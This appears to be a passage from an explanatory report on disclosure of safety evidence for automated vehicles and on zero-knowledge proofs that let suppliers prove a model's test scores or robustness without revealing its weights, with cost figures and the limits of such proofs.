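The best-documented dispute concerns Autosteer, a Tesla function that helps keep the car in its lane. In January 2017, NHTSA reported that crash rates had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed it. A small consultancy, Quality Control Systems, asked for the data. NHTSA refused because Tesla considered them confidential, and the consultancy sued. In 2018 a federal judge rejected most of the agency's arguments, and NHTSA released the data.

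The consultancy found that only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had complete mileage records. Among those cars, the crash rate rose by 59% after Autosteer was installed. This shows that the 40% figure had no sound basis, but it does not show that Autosteer caused crashes, because the cars were a small and possibly unusual group. NHTSA had the data all along but had not noticed the problem. A similar request might fail today, because in 2019 the US Supreme Court made it easier to treat business information as confidential.

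In January 2022 Waymo sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles to stop it releasing parts of a permit application in response to a public records request. The passages described crashes, how Waymo handles emergencies, and how its cars cope with San Francisco's tunnels and steep hills. Waymo argued that they were trade secrets and that releasing them would discourage investment. A Sacramento court ruled for Waymo that February. The regulator had already seen the passages, so the ruling affected only what the public could read.

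Outside experts can add to an official review, as they did in an older case about conventional software. NASA engineers studied Toyota's throttle control for NHTSA and reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic cause of unintended acceleration. Experts for injured drivers later spent more than a year reading the source code in a guarded room. One of them testified in 2013 that the software had serious defects and that NASA had wrongly believed the computer's memory was protected against errors. An Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash, and the company settled before the jury could set punitive damages. The experts' full report remains confidential, so other engineers cannot check it.

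After one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in 2023, Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. It did not rely on trade secrecy to withhold this. The company later paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000.

### Who should see the safety case

Some developers think that only the authority should see the full safety case. A supplier that trusts the authority to keep its secrets has less reason to play down its failed tests. If it expected the public to learn of them, it might run fewer tests or describe the results vaguely. The Autosteer case is the main evidence against this position, because an authority that works alone can make a basic error that nobody outside can correct.

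Independent assessors under a duty of secrecy would reduce that problem. They can specialise in learned components and compare modules from several suppliers, which few authorities have the staff to do. But the supplier usually chooses and pays its assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. An authority could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the assessor and billing the supplier. The duty of secrecy also prevents an assessor who disagrees with the authority's decision from explaining why in public.

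The justification for publication is different because pedestrians, who never agreed to share the road with the bus, have a claim to know why someone considers it safe. Outsiders may also notice hazards that the developers missed. A wheelchair user, for instance, might see that none of the published tests included a person being pushed backwards down a kerb. At least one complete safety case for a learned pedestrian detector is already public, but it comes from SMIRK, a research project on emergency braking that had no product to protect. A company could publish a summary with its main claims, ODD and results in each condition, and keep the weights and detailed designs private.

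The main objection to full publication is security. If the bus module misses people who wear a certain pattern, an attacker could learn from a published safety case which pattern to print. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but they consider it risky to rely on secrecy because the weakness exists whether or not anyone publishes it. Security researchers have followed this reasoning since 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy obtains the system.

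Under coordinated disclosure, however, security researchers first report a weakness privately to the developer, then publish it after allowing time for a repair. Hall and colleagues also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that openness helps only if people study the code and developers fix the faults quickly.

That second condition is a problem for trained networks. A programmer can often correct a software fault in days. To correct the pattern fault, the supplier may have to collect images, retrain the network, repeat the tests and get a new approval, and every bus remains exposed in the meantime. Kerckhoffs's principle also assumes that users can quickly change the key, which is the only thing they keep secret. A supplier cannot replace leaked weights so easily. These differences justify a longer delay before disclosing specific attacks, but they do not justify hiding ordinary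 limits, such as poor detection in fog, which attackers cannot create at will and bus operators need to know about.

### Proving a test result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The supplier could use one to prove the module's test score to a bus maker who may not see the weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a system that works roughly as follows:

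1. The supplier publishes a fingerprint of the weights, a short code calculated from them. Nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint, and the supplier cannot find other weights that match it.
2. A program translates the network's calculation into a long list of equations.
3. The supplier runs the network on each test image and produces a proof that the hidden weights, the image and the output satisfy the equations.
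4. The bus maker checks the proofs against the fingerprint and counts the correct outputs.

Checking a calculation can take far less work than repeating it. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Recalculating C takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random list of 1,000 numbers, r, and test whether

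A · (B · r) = C · r

This takes only three million multiplications. If C contains an error and each number in r comes from two billion possibilities, the chance that the two sides still agree is at most one in two billion. Many proof systems use related random checks. The checker never receives the weights, and the supplier masks its answers with random numbers so that they reveal nothing else.

The supplier can also choose what to hide. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) describes proofs that hide the weights, the images or both, with a published fingerprint of whatever is hidden. The network's general structure usually remains visible.

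South and colleagues suggest another use, which could help after a collision. Investigators with a recorded image and the module's output could challenge the supplier to prove that the approved network produced that output from that image. The supplier can calculate a proof later, so the bus would not have to wait for one on every image.

### What the proofs cost

Proving a network's output takes much longer than running the network. In 2024, South and colleagues needed 46 minutes and a 219-gigabyte file to prove one output from a language model with 250,000 weights. Proving one output from an image generator with about a million weights took 142 seconds. At that speed, proving the results of a test with 30,000 obstacles would take 49 days on one machine.

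Newer systems handle far larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved the output of a language model with 32 billion weights and described FlashProve, an Anthropic system that works on an even larger model. The table also includes PANDA, which proves robustness instead of a test score.

| System | Largest model | What it proves | Cost | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion weights, of which 16 billion are active at a time | The next word or word fragment after a text | About 71 to 93 times the normal processing time | Yes |
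| Sable | 32 billion weights | A complete reply | 41 to 50 times the normal processing time | No |
| PANDA | 2.9 million weights | Robustness around one image | 100 to 1,000 times the ordinary robustness calculation | Yes by design, but not in the version tested |

Song (2026) gives the overhead of FlashProve in *FlashProve-Next* and notes that the FlashProve report has not been peer reviewed. If an image detector had the same overhead and normally took 10 milliseconds per image, 30,000 proofs would take six to eight hours. Image networks may behave differently, but proving at roughly this speed would be acceptable for a test that the supplier runs once per software version, though far too slow for braking.

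Both large systems prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because the rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic is difficult to prove. This version can behave differently from the original. In Solberg's tests, the two chose the same next word or fragment in 86.3% of cases. A proof about one version is weak evidence about the other, so the bus would have to run the version in the proof. Running a whole-number version is more realistic in vehicles than in data centres, since many small vehicle computers already run networks this way.

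Song avoids the substitute by checking randomly chosen parts of the original calculation. But with the default settings, the check can accept an answer even if almost half of the calculation is wrong. That may be enough to catch a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, but a single wrong output can matter in a bus.

### Proving robustness

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes PANDA, which proves that no disturbance within a stated limit changes a network's output for a given image. The supplier first calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take under such disturbances. To do this, it replaces each curved function with two straight lines, one always above the curve and one always below it. The proof then confirms that the lines are valid and that the ranges follow from the hidden weights. The image, the size of the disturbance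 and the network's layout are public.

For the largest networks, which read handwritten digits, a proof took up to about five and a half minutes per image to generate and 14 seconds to check. A proof for a much smaller network that chooses actions for a lunar lander took 37 seconds to generate. For simplicity, Zhong and colleagues tested a version of the code that did not hide the weights, and they estimate that hiding them would multiply the proving time by a small constant. Their guarantee covers only the whole-number version of the network. Like any robustness certificate, it applies to one image and does not show that the output is correct.

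### A correct score on the wrong test

A valid proof shows that the network got a certain score on certain images. South and colleagues acknowledge that such a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the supplier tested the module only from car height, even a valid proof of a perfect score is little evidence of how it will perform on the bus. The labels may also be wrong. Allen and colleagues similarly point out that proving where data came from does not prove that they are correct. A camera could sign each image to show that it is genuine, but the signature would not reveal that a labeller had overlooked a child.

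The supplier could also choose the test set that gives the best result. Suppose its network misses 1% of pedestrians and it has 20 test sets of 300 pedestrians each. The chance that the network misses no one in any one set is about 5%, but the chance that this happens in at least one of the 20 is 63%. The supplier could then publish a valid proof for that set alone, and a bus maker who applied the 3/n rule would wrongly conclude that the miss rate was below 1%.

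A proof also covers only what someone thought to check. An assessor who looks through the failed images may notice that most of them show people with umbrellas. A bus maker who receives only a proven score cannot see these images, so the proof cannot replace an assessor with access to them.

The authority could largely prevent the supplier from training on the test images by choosing them itself and keeping them secret until the supplier has published the fingerprint of its weights, which fixes the network. The supplier must then see the images, because it has to run the network on them to produce the proof. The authority therefore needs new images for the next version, unless it runs the test inside a hardware enclave that hides the images from the supplier and the weights from the authority.
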